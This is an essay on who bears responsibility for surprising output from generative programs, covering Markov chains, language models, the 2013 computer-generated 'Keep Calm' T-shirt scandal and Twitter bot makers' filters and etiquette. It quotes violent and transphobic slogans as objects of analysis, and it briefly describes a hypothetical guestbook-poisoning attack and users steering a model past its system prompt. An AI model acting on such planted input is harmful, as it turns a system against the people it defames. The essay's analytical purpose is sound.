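# How makers of generative systems have assigned responsibility for unpredictable output

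## Who can be held responsible when a program's output surprises its maker

A generative system is a program that produces text, images or actions its maker has not individually written or chosen. Examples include bots that post random jokes, chatbots, image generators and the AI agents that now send emails or place orders with little step-by-step direction. Most of their output is harmless, but some is threatening, obscene or false, and the maker can often truthfully say that nobody wrote or intended it.

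In 2016 a group of researchers and bot makers met at the research institute Data & Society and wrote a short manifesto, *Botifesto* (Woolley, boyd and colleagues, 2016). The group called bots "semi-autonomous" because a bot's behaviour comes partly from what its programmer intended and partly from algorithms that respond to a huge variety of input. They asked who is ethically and legally responsible for what a bot does, but concluded little more than that responsibility exists and is complicated.

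Output counts as unpredictable here if its maker did not foresee that particular output, even if the maker could have foreseen its general kind. Someone who plays cricket beside a greenhouse, for example, can foresee a broken pane without knowing which one it will be. How far a maker could have foreseen trouble depends a good deal on how the program works.

### How programs produce text that nobody wrote

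The simplest method is to fill a template from lists of words. In 1952 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey programmed the Manchester Mark 1, an early computer, to write love letters this way. One sentence pattern was "my *adjective noun adverb verb* your *adjective noun*." The program filled each gap with a random word from a list Strachey had compiled from a thesaurus.

If a template has six gaps and twenty candidate words for each, it can produce 64 million sentences. Reading one a second without stopping would take about two years, so the maker can approve every word and still never have seen most of the sentences. Templates are still easier to control than the systems that came later, because their word lists are finite and usually short enough to read. A maker who deletes every violent verb also removes every sentence that needs one. Makers lose that advantage if they import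 a long list and never look through it.

A Markov chain needs no template. The program goes through a body of existing text, counts which words follow which, and then writes by drawing each next word in proportion to those counts. In the version with the shortest memory, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to introduce language models, only the current word matters:

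chance of a next word = (times the source has the current word followed by that word) ÷ (times the source has the current word)

A source might consist of two sentences, "I will kill the lights" and "We thanked the neighbours". Neither would worry anyone, and they share only the word "the".

| Current word | What can come next | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | I, We | 1/2 |
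| I | will | 1 |
| will | kill | 1 |
| kill | the | 1 |
| We | thanked | 1 |
| thanked | the | 1 |
| the | lights, neighbours | 1/2 |
| lights | (end of sentence) | 1 |
| neighbours | (end of sentence) | 1 |

The program chooses at random only twice, at the start and after "the", so it can produce four sentences, each with a probability of one in four. Two are the originals. The other two are "We thanked the lights", which is nonsensical, and "I will kill the neighbours". When the program reaches "the", it has no record of whether "kill" or "thanked" came before, so it can choose either ending.

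A maker might reach for a blocklist, a list of words that the program checks for and refuses to output. If the list contains "kill", it stops the threat and also the harmless sentence about the lights. If it contains the whole phrase "kill the neighbours", it works perfectly, but only a maker who had already thought of the phrase would have put it there. (A semi-random bot's tweeted threat did bring in the police in 2015.)

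If the program bases each word on the last two words instead of one, "kill the" can only lead to "lights" and the threat disappears. But with a source this small, the program can then only copy, so it produces nothing new. Jurafsky and Martin show the same thing at a larger scale with Shakespeare. When their program works from four-word sequences, it produces "It cannot be but so", whose words come straight from *King John*. In a large source, many two-word and three-word sequences recur in different settings, so the program can again join parts of different passages, sometimes with odd results.

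Generating unpredictable text doesn't require a computer. The mathematician Claude Shannon did it by hand in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, turned to another page and read until he found that word again, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process with the new word. One sample contains the words "frontal attack on an English writer". Shannon wanted to see how closely word pairs alone can approach ordinary English, but the sample is also an early example of this kind of procedure producing a menacing phrase that need not appear in the source book.

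Makers control a Markov chain's output most strongly through their choice of source text. Jurafsky and Martin found no overlap between the sentences they generated from Shakespeare and those they generated from the *Wall Street Journal*. Makers have a fair idea of what the program might produce from a fixed set of old novels, but they give up most of that control if they use whatever strangers are posting that day.

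A large language model also writes by drawing one word after another (strictly, one token, which is a word or part of a word). But it computes the probabilities from all the preceding text, often many thousands of words, and uses a neural network instead of looking up counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, use the opening "so long and thanks for". In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one of these words, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a word other than the most likely one.

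The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the model guess the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and correct it each time it is wrong. They then train it further on sample instructions with good responses, on pairs of answers from which a person or another model chose one and rejected the other, and on problems with checkable solutions. Training on the pairs makes answers like the rejected ones less probable but not impossible.

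A language model can surprise its maker in more ways than a word list can. As with the word list, the words are drawn partly at random. The output also depends on the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and nobody can read through them the way Strachey could read through a list of adjectives. Strangers also supply part of the text that the model continues. The maker usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's text without showing the user. The model continues a single string containing both, so a user's words can lead it to produce output that the maker wrote the instructions to prevent.

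A chatbot's output is also harder to trace. Anyone can find the two sentences that "I will kill the neighbours" came from, but a chatbot's maker often cannot find the source of its output, and may never have seen the training data because another company did the training.

Agents work on the same principle. Jurafsky and Martin describe an agent as a language model that can act by calling other programs. The only technical change is that the tokens it can generate include actions, such as searching the web or ordering from a supplier. An unlucky output can then be a purchase or a sent message, which is harder to take back than a sentence on a screen.

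### Four meanings of "responsible"

Makers often want a program's output to surprise them. In *Bots*, an essay from the Data & Society workshop, the poet and bot maker Allison Parrish explained that poets use automatic procedures because they produce phrases that would never occur to a writer working from inspiration alone. Parrish also warned that the appearance of automation tends to weaken an author's sense of responsibility, and insisted that automated agents always carry out the will of their creators.

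That last claim seems too strong. The Data & Society manifesto, which Parrish co-wrote, grants that people program some bots specifically to do things their creators did not anticipate, and it would be odd to say that a maker willed a sentence she would have deleted on sight. She did will the procedure, knowing roughly what it might produce. Whether that makes her responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

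The philosopher Nicole Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to explain the source of several common disputes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier shown that the word has several meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that it was his duty. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Hart identified four kinds of responsibility: role, cause, liability and capacity. The four senses that matter most for generative systems are based partly on Hart's list but don't quite match it.

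The weakest sense of responsibility is having caused the output. Storms are responsible for floods in this sense, and whoever typed "We thanked the neighbours" is partly responsible for the threat in the example above. Almost everyone involved with a system helped cause its output, so causation alone does little to settle who should be held responsible.

Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, sets out the two conditions for deserving blame at the core of Hart's view: a person must be able to understand the considerations that bear on what they are doing and to direct their own behaviour. Most makers of software easily meet both conditions, so the argument is usually about what they could have expected and what they did about it.

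Luck makes it harder to assign responsibility. *Influential Machines*, a book on how computer programs persuade, describes a designer who releases two chatbots that learn from the people they talk to. One attracts people struggling with depression and helps them. Bigoted trolls take up the other, and it starts posting racist messages. Most people would blame the designer for the second bot, although the designer used the same technology and made the same decisions for both.

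*Influential Machines* argues that the thought a designer gave to possible harm should affect how much they are blamed, which seems right. It also argues that designers do even better to build a bot that argues against hate speech than one that merely avoids it. That is more doubtful, because a bot that argues with strangers about racism will also produce more unchecked sentences on a subject where mistakes hurt people.

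Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to suffer a penalty. It can fall on people who deserve no blame. In many legal systems, for example, an employer pays for harm that an employee does in the course of work, even if the employer was careful. Someone can also behave badly without being liable, if no law covers what they did.

A maker can also be responsible in the sense of owing an explanation and a repair. A parent whose toddler knocks over a stranger's coffee apologises and cleans up, and nobody takes this as an admission of guilt. For the maker of a generative system, this duty means explaining what happened, taking the output down, apologising to whoever it hurt and changing the program. The duty comes mostly from a person's position, like a captain's duty to passengers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mutual accountability and the extent of a person's sphere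 of responsibility among the everyday questions that a concern with free will does not address.

An invented case shows how blame, legal liability and the duty to explain and fix a program can fall on different people. A volunteer writes a Markov poetry bot for a town library and agrees to maintain it. The library runs the bot on its own social media account, and the bot takes its words from an online guestbook. A visitor works out the method and signs the guestbook with innocent-looking lines that the bot will splice into an accusation of theft against a local baker. The bot posts the accusation. The visitor, the volunteer and the library all helped cause it, but the visitor deserves the blame. If the baker sues, a court may well find the library liable because it published the accusation. The volunteer owes everyone an explanation and a version of the bot that won't do it again, because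 he or she agreed to maintain it.

If there were no visitor and the accusation arose by chance from honest guestbook entries, perhaps nobody would deserve much blame. Philosophers call this supposed situation a responsibility gap. The baker would still have a false accusation to deal with, the library might still be liable, and the program would still need fixing.

### The candidates and what they control

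The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that philosophers have usually discussed moral responsibility in terms of people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. A commercial chatbot does not fit that description well, because several companies and a member of the public may each have contributed to a single sentence it produces, and each had its own means of preventing that sentence.

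| Candidate | Role | What it typically controls |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Designs and builds the system | Word lists or source text, choice of model, system prompt, blocklists and other filters |
| Operator | Runs the system, and may also be its maker | Whether a person checks output before publication; the off switch |
| Model supplier | Provides the language model that other makers build on | Training data, training methods, what the model tends to refuse; sometimes access to the model |
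| Platform | Hosts the output | Rules for automated accounts, removal of posts, suspension of accounts |
| User | Prompts or talks to the system | The prompt, and whether to pass the result on |
| The machine | Produces the output | The particular words or actions, within limits that people set |

The operator of most bots decides to publish only once, by switching the bot on, and that decision covers everything it will ever produce. Having a person read each post before it goes out would restore the ordinary role of an editor, but the operator would lose much of the convenience that made automation attractive.

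The ability to stop a program depends partly on how it is distributed. Some suppliers offer their models only through an app or a programming interface, so they can alter the model or cut a customer off. Others release the weights, the numbers that define the model. Anyone can then run it on their own machines, and the supplier has no practical way to stop a particular use. Platforms can remove an account, but that does not change the program behind it. In 2016 the Data & Society group observed that oversight of bots tended to fall to platforms, though companies like Twitter and Facebook could not catch every bot and did not want to.

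The remaining candidate is the machine itself. *Influential Machines* concludes that the sentence "I demand that the machine apologize" sounds silly. This is plainly right for a Markov chain, because a table of word counts meets neither of Hart's conditions. Language models are a harder case, because they can produce sensible reasons against making a threat and will often decline to write one. But a chatbot normally has no property with which a court could order it to pay compensation, and a person or company has to do any retraining or shutting down.

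The following cases, from 2013 to 2026, show whether the party that controlled the source material, the filters or the off switch was also the one held responsible for the output. They also show how far the public, the police and the courts have accepted "nobody could have predicted it" as an excuse.

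## Solid Gold Bomb's computer-written T-shirts, 2013

In early March 2013, shoppers on Amazon's British site found T-shirts with the slogans "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot" and "Keep Calm and Hit Her". The seller was Solid Gold Bomb, a company with five workers in Worcester, Massachusetts, whose founder, Michael Fowler, lived in Melbourne. Fowler said that nobody at the company had written the slogans or known about them. A program had generated them by filling in a template, much as Strachey's did for love letters, and a person could have read its list of verbs in an hour.

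### From a dictionary to a shop listing

Fowler began generating slogans by computer in 2011. "It's a numbers game," he told CNNMoney (2013), and his catalogue grew from 1,000 designs to more than 10 million. According to WTVR's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013), the number of shirts put the company at the top of Amazon's search results. Fowler printed a shirt only after a customer ordered it, so unsold designs cost him almost nothing.

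Early in 2012 he turned to "Keep Calm and Carry On", a British poster slogan from the Second World War, after hearing that a company was trying to trademark it. He later described what he did in a long apology, which Junkee's *These 'Keep Calm And Hit Her' T-Shirts Aren't Going Over Well* reprints in full:

1. He started with about 202,000 words, using computer dictionaries and online lists of verbs.
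2. He cut these to about 1,100, and then to just over 700 that were the right length for the poster's layout.
3. A script put each verb after "Keep Calm and" and added one of 16 endings, such as "On", "Off", "Him" or "Her".
4. The script drew each slogan in the style of the poster, placed it on a picture of a T-shirt and made up the product data from the product's name.

The blogger Pete Ashton worked out a similar procedure from the listings alone. In an explanation quoted in Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM* post, Ashton guessed that the program also submitted each design to Amazon with a stock description, then started again with another verb. Ashton counted 529,493 Solid Gold Bomb items on Amazon. With so many items, a shopper probably wouldn't find a particular slogan without searching for it, which may be why the violent ones were online for about a year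 before anyone complained.

### Reading the verbs or reading the slogans

In the 2013 MetaFilter forum thread *What if Skynet just wanted to piss us off?*, one person asked, "You couldn't proof a list of 700 words?" The question is fair, but the answer depends on whether the proofreader reads the verbs or the finished slogans. Seven hundred verbs with 16 endings each make about 11,200 slogans. Five seconds per item is longer than it takes to read a verb, but it gives the proofreader time to think of a second meaning.

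| What someone would read | Items | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| The original dictionary words | 202,000 | about 280 hours |
| The verbs left after both cuts | 700 | about 1 hour |
| Every "Keep Calm" slogan | 11,200 | about 15½ hours |
| Every design in the catalogue | 10 million | about 13,900 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work |

Reading the verbs is much quicker than reading the slogans because the program combines every verb with every ending. A seventeenth ending would take five seconds to read, but it would add 700 slogans, which would take another hour.

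Someone who spent an hour reviewing the verbs would have caught "rape", which is unacceptable with any ending, and surely "grope" as well. "Punch" is harder to catch because "Punch In" is what workers do at the start of a shift, while "Punch Her" describes an assault. "Hit" would look harmless too, especially to a company that mostly sold sports designs. A reviewer would have no reason to question either verb without considering the possible endings.

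A better check would be to read each verb with "her" after it. Reading those 700 short phrases would also take about an hour, and it would catch "hit" and "punch". The reader could then delete the bad pairs and keep "Punch In". Fifteen endings would still be unchecked, and words can combine in ways nobody thinks to check. The MetaFilter thread has a story about designers who spent weeks building a chat system in which children could only assemble sentences from menus of harmless words. They thought it was perfect until a 14-year-old boy tried it. Fowler's program would produce the bad combinations even without a mischievous user, because it was built to try every combination.

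People in the printing trade disagreed about the remedy. In Print & Promo Marketing's *Industry Reactions to Offensive T-shirt That Shut Down Screen Printer*, Dale Denham of the promotional products company Geiger said Fowler could have used a blocklist. Mary Grimm, who worked for another supplier, said a printer has to check every design. Blocklists soon became common among people who made Twitter bots.

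Fowler could have applied Grimm's rule to orders, reading each slogan as an order came in. WTVR put the company's sales before the scandal at 400 a day, so this would have taken about half an hour daily. It would have kept customers from receiving a shirt about rape, though by Fowler's account no such shirt ever existed. But people were angry about the listings, which would already have been public.

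Checking the inputs isn't always quicker than checking the output. The Hustle's *Who makes those insanely specific t-shirts on the internet?* describes a similar embarrassment in 2017, when an Amazon seller called my-handy-design offered phone cases decorated with toenail fungus and heroin spoons. Its owner, Tobias Hartmann, had generated more than 31,000 products from a stock library of 40 million images. He would have done better to check the products, which would take about 43 hours at five seconds each, than the library, which would take about 27 years of full-time work at the same rate.

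### "A computer error of my creation"

In its first statement, Solid Gold Bomb attributed the script to "only one member of our staff", which sounded as if a junior employee had made a mistake. In the longer apology, Fowler said he had written the script himself. He called the slogans "a computer error of my creation" and accepted responsibility.

Fowler's program did what he had written it to do, which was to use every verb on its list, and "rape" was one of them. "Computer error" would have been the right description only if the program had misread the list and printed words that weren't on it. The mistake was Fowler's. He told CNNMoney that he had imported the list all at once and not gone over it carefully. Some of the press moved the blame even further from him than he had. Popular Science's *"Keep Calm And Rape," Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* asked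 who had thought the shirts were a good idea and answered that "it wasn't a who. It was an algorithm".

The rest of the apology is mostly better than its most quoted phrase. Fowler admitted carelessness, denied intent and said that he alone should accept responsibility. He explained the procedure in enough detail for strangers to find the weak point, and promised to delete the whole series. This provides much of the explanation and repair that a maker owes. The opening is poor, however, because Fowler apologised "for the offensive response this has created", which, as a Boing Boing commenter noticed, is an apology for how other people reacted.

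He also wrote that if any of the shirts had sold, the company would have pulled the series at once. That is plausible, since an employee would have had to print the shirt and would presumably have read it. It also means that the company did not look at a slogan until a customer had paid for it. About 20 orders did arrive as the scandal broke, and Fowler cancelled and refunded them.

### Was it really an accident?

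Many people thought the story was an excuse. Ms.'s *Keep Calm and Prepare To Be Offended* called it unbelievable that nobody in the company was in charge of quality control. But that is the most plausible part of the story, because a handful of people cannot read 10 million designs, and the business made money because they didn't try. One MetaFilter commenter pointed out that the method leaves the proofreading to the customer.

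Junkee asked why, if someone cut 202,000 words to 1,100, they decided to keep "rape". A MetaFilter commenter argued that English has more than 700 short verbs, so Fowler must have used some criterion besides length and probably chose the words himself. Others replied that a line or two of code could have removed every word too wide for the design. Fowler's account supports them for the second cut, which he attributed to length and appearance. He never said how he made the first cut, to 1,100 words. He could have kept only the words on a ready-made list of verbs, without anyone reading them, but that is a guess.

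Junkee also asked why there were shirts about hitting and raping "her" but none about "him". The evidence conflicts on whether "him" shirts existed. Fowler gave "Him" as one of his endings, and Gizmodo's *Amazon Blocks The Sale of Gross, Auto-Generated "Keep Calm and Rape Her" Shirts* lists a "Him" version of the rape slogan, but a Boing Boing commenter said there was a "love her" shirt and no "love him". If the commenter was right, "him" was missing from friendly slogans as well as violent ones, which suggests a gap in the list of endings rather than a decision about violence. That is only a partial defence, because somebody picked the 16 endings by hand, or at least could have read them in a minute and a half, and a list with "her" but not "him" would direct every violent verb at women.

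The best evidence that the slogans were accidental is that so many of them make no sense. The Representation Project's *Amazon UK Selling "Keep Calm and Rape A Lot" T-shirts*, a campaigning post written while the shirts were still on sale, mentioned "Keep Calm and Rape In" and raised the possibility that the whole thing was a mistake. Someone trying to sell jokes about rape is unlikely to have written that slogan. Fowler's claim that his company never meant to make shirts in poor taste is weaker, because Junkee found the company still selling one that said "no fat chicks".

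Fowler very probably didn't intend the slogans, but he could easily have foreseen that kind of slogan. He could know that a big list of English verbs contains some nasty ones without having imagined "Keep Calm and Knife Her" specifically. Another MetaFilter commenter proposed that whoever presses the button is responsible for everything their machine does, and that they can share or transfer this responsibility but cannot make it disappear. That seems about right for a program this simple.

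The writer and artist James Bridle (2017), in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, put more weight on the circumstances. Bridle accepted that nobody set out to create the shirts, but pointed out that neither the maker nor the distributor noticed them, and called the scale and logic of the system "complicit". Scale explains why nobody looked, but it doesn't excuse Fowler much, since he chose to go from 1,000 designs to 10 million. Bridle's point about the distributor is stronger.

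### What Amazon did

Customers began complaining to Amazon on Friday 1 March. The Washington Examiner, citing the BBC, reported that the shirts were still available several hours later. Amazon first disabled the "add to cart" button and then, at about 2 p.m. on Saturday, took down everything the company sold on the British site. It had been slower with slogans that didn't contain the word "rape". At noon on Saturday, The Herald found "Keep Calm and Knife Her" among 8,425 of the company's shirts still on the site. (Ashton's far higher count may include different sizes and colours.)

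Amazon said little about this. A spokesman said that "those items are not available for sale", but UPI (2013) reported that the "Hit Her" shirt was still on sale that Saturday in Britain and Germany.

Several British politicians treated Amazon as responsible too. Lord Prescott, a former deputy prime minister, accused it of making money from domestic violence. The Daily Beast's *Rape Slogan T-Shirts Spark Outrage* (2013) reported that Harriet Harman, the opposition's culture spokeswoman, wanted Amazon to make a substantial donation and to give any profits from the shirts to a women's refuge. If Fowler was right that none had sold, there were no profits to give. The trade site ChannelX (2013) instead called Solid Gold Bomb the real culprit and regretted that Amazon had been "dragged into" the affair.

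ChannelX is right about who made the mistake, but Amazon also played a part. It had hosted the listings for a year, and searching clothing titles for "rape" would have quickly found the worst of them. Someone would have had to limit the search to clothing, because a search of the whole site would also have returned serious books on the subject. Finding "Hit Her" would have taken more thought. Amazon let sellers add products in bulk at no charge, and in this case it acted only after customers objected.

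The same thing happened five years later with neo-Nazi merchandise. Congressman Keith Ellison wrote to Amazon that it was either refusing to enforce its own policies or too big to police itself. Fortune (2018) reported that Amazon then removed the products that broke its rules and permanently blocked the sellers' accounts.

### What happened to the company

Amazon, Solid Gold Bomb's main sales channel, had shut the company's accounts entirely, baby clothes included. Over that first weekend orders fell from the usual 800 to three. When Amazon let Fowler back three weeks later, it had erased his sales history, so his shirts ranked lower in searches. Orders settled at about 100 a day. Fowler stopped paying himself, put in $35,000 of his own money and dismissed half the staff, including the art director.

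In June a shipping problem finally put the company out of business. Fowler told the last three employees by phone because he couldn't afford the $4,000 air fare to Massachusetts. He expected to owe $125,000 to a clothing supplier and a shipping partner, and was still getting death threats. "It's my fault, and I paid dearly," he said. His employees lost their jobs, though by his account they'd had no part in writing the script.

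Fowler worked as a stray dog catcher and a traffic guard, then went back to selling T-shirts. The Hustle reports that he still uses a program to generate millions of slogans, but now takes the words only from lists of popular names.

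## Two Headlines and the rules Twitter bot makers set themselves, 2013–2016

Fowler's list of verbs didn't change, so he could have checked it once. Many of the bots that artists and hobbyists ran on Twitter in the same years took their words from sources that changed by the hour, so their makers couldn't check the words in advance. The makers needed automatic checks and some idea of what they owed to the strangers who saw the output, and they worked out both mostly among themselves.

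### How Two Headlines made its jokes

Darius Kazemi, an internet artist who works under the name Tiny Subversions, made his first Twitter bot in 2012. In April 2016 he explained one of his most popular bots, @TwoHeadlines, in a group interview with the website Autostraddle. Allison Parrish had sent him someone's joke about confusing two things in the day's news, and he wrote a program to make such jokes automatically. It takes a headline from the front page of Google News and replaces the person or thing the story is about with one from another headline. In Kazemi's example, "The Pope bestows sainthood on Mother Theresa" becomes "The Pope bestows sainthood on Microsoft". *What is a Twitter bot?* (White, 2015) quotes some of the bot's real tweets, including "Google to buy Syria" and "Report: United States Senate arrested for marijuana possession".

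Kazemi at first saw little need to filter the results, because professional news sites don't put racial slurs in their headlines. But combining two harmless headlines can produce an offensive one, just as a Markov chain can build a threat from two harmless sentences. If the bot replaced an actress with an actor in a headline about an awards ceremony, it could post "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress". Some of the bot's fans found such jokes especially funny, but Kazemi thought they were transphobic because they depend on the idea that a man in a dress is inherently ridiculous.

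In *Transphobic joke detection* (2015), Kazemi estimated that about one joke in 200 was transphobic, or one every couple of weeks, so the bot posted about 14 jokes a day. At five seconds each, he could have read and approved a day's jokes in little more than a minute. But he would have had to do this every day for as long as the bot ran, and several times a day if the jokes were to keep up with the news.

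He might also have found the problem before launch. Rosenberg (2016), in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*, quotes advice that Kazemi gave to the journalist Sarah Jeong: run the program a million times, skim as much of the output as possible, and redesign the program to exclude whatever looks bad. Two Headlines would have needed far less reading than that. If one joke in 200 is bad, and the bad ones turn up independently of each other, then

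chance of meeting at least one bad joke in *n* jokes = 1 − (199/200)ⁿ

That comes to 39 per cent after 100 jokes, 63 per cent after 200 and 95 per cent after 600, which would take 50 minutes to read. But the jokes are not really independent. Headlines about red carpet dresses cluster around awards ceremonies, so a maker who tested the program in a quiet week could easily have read 600 jokes and found nothing wrong.

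### A detector for one kind of joke

Kazemi had started on a fix and let it drop. On 23 June 2015, at a programming conference called Open Source Bridge, he finished it and added it to the running bot. The fix relies on name data from Open Gender Tracker, a project by Irene Ros and Adam Hyland that uses real records to estimate how likely a first name is to belong to a man or a woman. The data is nearly certain about "Mike" and undecided about "Casey". For each joke, the program does the following:

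1. It takes the first word of the old subject and the first word of the new one, and treats both as first names.
2. It looks up the probable gender of each.
3. If one is male and the other female, it throws the joke away and makes another.
4. In every other case it posts the joke, even if one of the words is missing from the name data.

The second swap in the table is Kazemi's own example of a mistake. The other two use invented headlines about a red carpet dress.

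| Old subject | New subject | First words | Name data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Smith | Bruce Willis | Jennifer, Bruce | female, male | Blocked, as Kazemi intended |
| Star Wars | Sean Combs | Star, Sean | female, male | Blocked by mistake, because "Star" is also a woman's name |
| First Lady | Bruce Willis | First, Bruce | presumably no entry, male | Posted by mistake |

The first and third swaps produce the same sentence, "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress". The program blocks one and posts the other because it checks only the two subjects, not the sentence. It would also allow a male actor called Casey, since the data doesn't establish whether that name is male or female.

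For the same reason, most of the good jokes the program blocks probably don't involve odd cases like "Star Wars". For example, it blocks replacing Angela Merkel with Bruce Willis in "Angela Merkel wins vote on budget", even though the joke would be harmless.

Kazemi could have had the bot look for words like "her" in the headline and block the joke only if the new subject had a man's name. This would have caught the First Lady case and let the budget joke through, but it would have missed one of his own examples, "Bruce Willis talks about growing up as a little Palestinian girl", unless he had also thought to add "girl" to the list. He would then have had another word list to maintain. His actual version is cruder, but it works for wordings he never imagined, provided both subjects begin with names the data recognises.

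He also called gender detection "super tricky and fraught" and advised other programmers to avoid it, particularly for advertising or anything else that interferes with people's lives. He defended his own use of it by saying that his program sorts jokes and not people, and that at worst it would leave Sean Combs out of a tweet.

### Ten good jokes for one bad one

Kazemi wrote that he was willing to throw away ten jokes that might be good to catch one that was definitely bad. Suppose the program makes 2,000 jokes, about 20 weeks' worth at the bot's usual pace. At a rate of one bad joke in 200, ten of them are bad. If the detector catches all ten and blocks ten good jokes for each, it blocks 110 jokes and posts 1,890. He loses about 5 per cent of his good jokes, and only one in eleven of the blocked jokes is bad.

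Such a filter suits Two Headlines because nobody is waiting for any particular joke, and the program makes a new one whenever it throws one away. Followers see the usual number of tweets and can't tell that anything is missing. The filter would be bad for most other purposes, since people would stop using, for example, an email program that threw away ten real messages for every piece of spam.

Kazemi said he would accept losing ten good jokes for each bad one blocked. He was not reporting a measured ratio, but the real one may have been close. If 30 per cent of subjects start with a man's first name and 10 per cent with a woman's, then 6 per cent of random swaps pair a man's name with a woman's. Blocking those swaps would remove 120 of 2,000 jokes, including 110 good ones if it caught all ten bad ones. If two bad jokes got through because they had a subject like "First Lady", followers would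 still see a bad joke only about every ten weeks instead of every two.

Kazemi ended his post by apologising "to the whole world, and especially trans people", for jokes the bot had made at their expense. He admitted that he hadn't held the bot to his own standards and asked people to contact him if any of his bots did something similar. His apology is better than Fowler's, which began by regretting the response to the T-shirts, because Kazemi said who had been hurt and why, and had already fixed the bot.

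His weak point is how long he took to act. The bot was running by April 2014 at the latest, so by his own estimate it had posted about 30 of these jokes before he stopped them. He could not have predicted the first one, and perhaps he could not have been expected to think of the type, but after that he knew about it. He also had the name data, which he had packaged for other programmers a few months before the conference, and the check is only about a dozen lines of code.

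In the Autostraddle interview, Parrish, who had given Kazemi the idea for the bot, thanked him for the detector because without it, she said, she couldn't have been in the bot's audience. She said makers should ask who gets to be in the audience of what they are making, because if they never ask, the audience will be people just like themselves.

### Blocking a word and losing a country

The detector dealt with one kind of joke in one bot, but Kazemi already had a more general tool for slurs. He had been copying a file of forbidden words from bot to bot, and in September 2013 he released it as wordfilter, a free package that other programmers could add to their own bots with a line or two of code. In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) gave his rule of thumb that his bots shouldn't say anything he wouldn't say himself. The list is therefore personal. It contains racist, sexist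 and ableist terms but no ordinary swear words, which he doesn't object to, and he warned that he might reject other people's suggestions.

The package looks for forbidden strings anywhere in a text, including inside longer words. It rejects any sentence containing "homogenous", because the first four letters can be an insult to gay people, and any sentence that mentions Pakistan, because the first four letters are a slur against South Asians. Kazemi knew this but was "willing to lose a few words". He explained that people keep inventing insults by joining a slur to another word, and that he couldn't possibly keep up with them. If the package matched only whole words, every new compound would get through until he heard of it.

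Five years later, in *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) quoted that sentence and objected that Pakistan is a country and not just a word. They argued that blocking the word makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible. More broadly, they argued that deleting slurs does nothing about racism and mainly spares makers from dealing with it. They quoted the novelist Gloria Naylor, who described how her grandmother's friends used the worst of the anti-Black slurs among themselves with quite different meanings, a distinction a blocklist can't make. Schlesinger and her colleagues wanted chatbots that can discuss race well, and proposed training them on many kinds of conversation about it.

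Kazemi had a reasonable case for his own bots. They mostly didn't talk to anyone, so he lost only a joke when the filter blocked a word, as with Two Headlines. A chatbot user will notice if she says her family comes from Pakistan and gets a change of subject or a warning. Even in a bot that only posts, the losses are less random than "a few words" suggests. Few people would miss "homogenous", but a news bot that never mentions Pakistan leaves out about 200 million people, who are among those the slur is aimed at.

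Kazemi could have avoided most of the loss by having the program delete "Pakistan" and "Pakistani" from a copy of the sentence and then check what remained. The slur would still set off the filter, alone or in new compounds. His difficulty with keeping up applies to insults, which people invent all the time, but hardly to the names of countries. An insult built on the full word "Pakistani" would get through, but that seems a minor drawback. The package's documentation, *wordfilter* (2013), describes commands to add words, remove words or clear the list, so anyone who disagreed with Kazemi could have changed it. But removing the string altogether would let the slur back in, and most people who install a free package probably never look at the list.

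Blocklists also miss a great deal, including the Bruce Willis joke, which contains nothing on any list of slurs. Rob Dubbin's bot Olivia Taters, which tweeted in the style of a teenager, kept producing tweets that got around his filters. According to Boing Boing (2016), which quoted from Jeong's article, most of the bot makers Jeong interviewed deleted offensive tweets by hand, and Dubbin seemed to do so more than the others.

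Parrish told Autostraddle that harm comes from the intention behind language and the setting in which people encounter it, while a program has little to work with except the words themselves. She concluded that nobody could write a program whose language is always harmless. Her conclusion still holds. A maker today could use a language model to check whether each finished headline mocks trans people, and it would probably catch the First Lady case, but it would still make mistakes.

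### Rules about strangers, targets and sources

Kazemi posted his first written rules, *Basic Twitter bot etiquette* (2013), two weeks after Amazon took down Fowler's shirts. None of the four rules is about offensive words. A bot should not mention or follow people who haven't opted in, use a hashtag that other people are already using, or exceed Twitter's limits on how often a program may act. Kazemi suggested that makers could automate consent by having the bot keep a list of everyone who had sent it the words "mention me".

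Kazemi followed these rules himself. I Love E-Poetry's *Darius at GDC by Darius Kazemi* describes a bot that impersonated him at a games conference he couldn't attend. The bot mentioned only friends who had agreed to it and didn't use the conference's hashtag.

Rules like these limit the damage from bad output, because a bad joke on the bot's own page mainly reaches people who chose to follow it. They also cover bots whose output is entirely predictable. A bot known as Robot J McCarthy replied to people who mentioned communism or socialism on Twitter with put-downs in the style of a 1950s anti-communist. Its maker presumably knew what it would say, and many of the people who got the replies felt harassed. *Ethical bot-making*, an undated set of guidelines, puts the bot's total at two and a half million tweets, which would be nearly 1,000 a day even if spread over seven years. It points out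 that a person who tells an off-colour joke can correct themselves and move on, while a bot can repeat the joke hundreds of times a day for years.

Another rule was that bots should joke at the expense of people with high social status, not low. Leonard Richardson's essay "Bots Should Punch Up", which Kazemi recommended in 2015, compares bots with comedians. *Ethical bot-making* summarises the idea as coming from comedy, where many people hold this view about jokes. The joke about the Senate's arrest for marijuana possession clearly follows the rule, while the red carpet jokes clearly break it.

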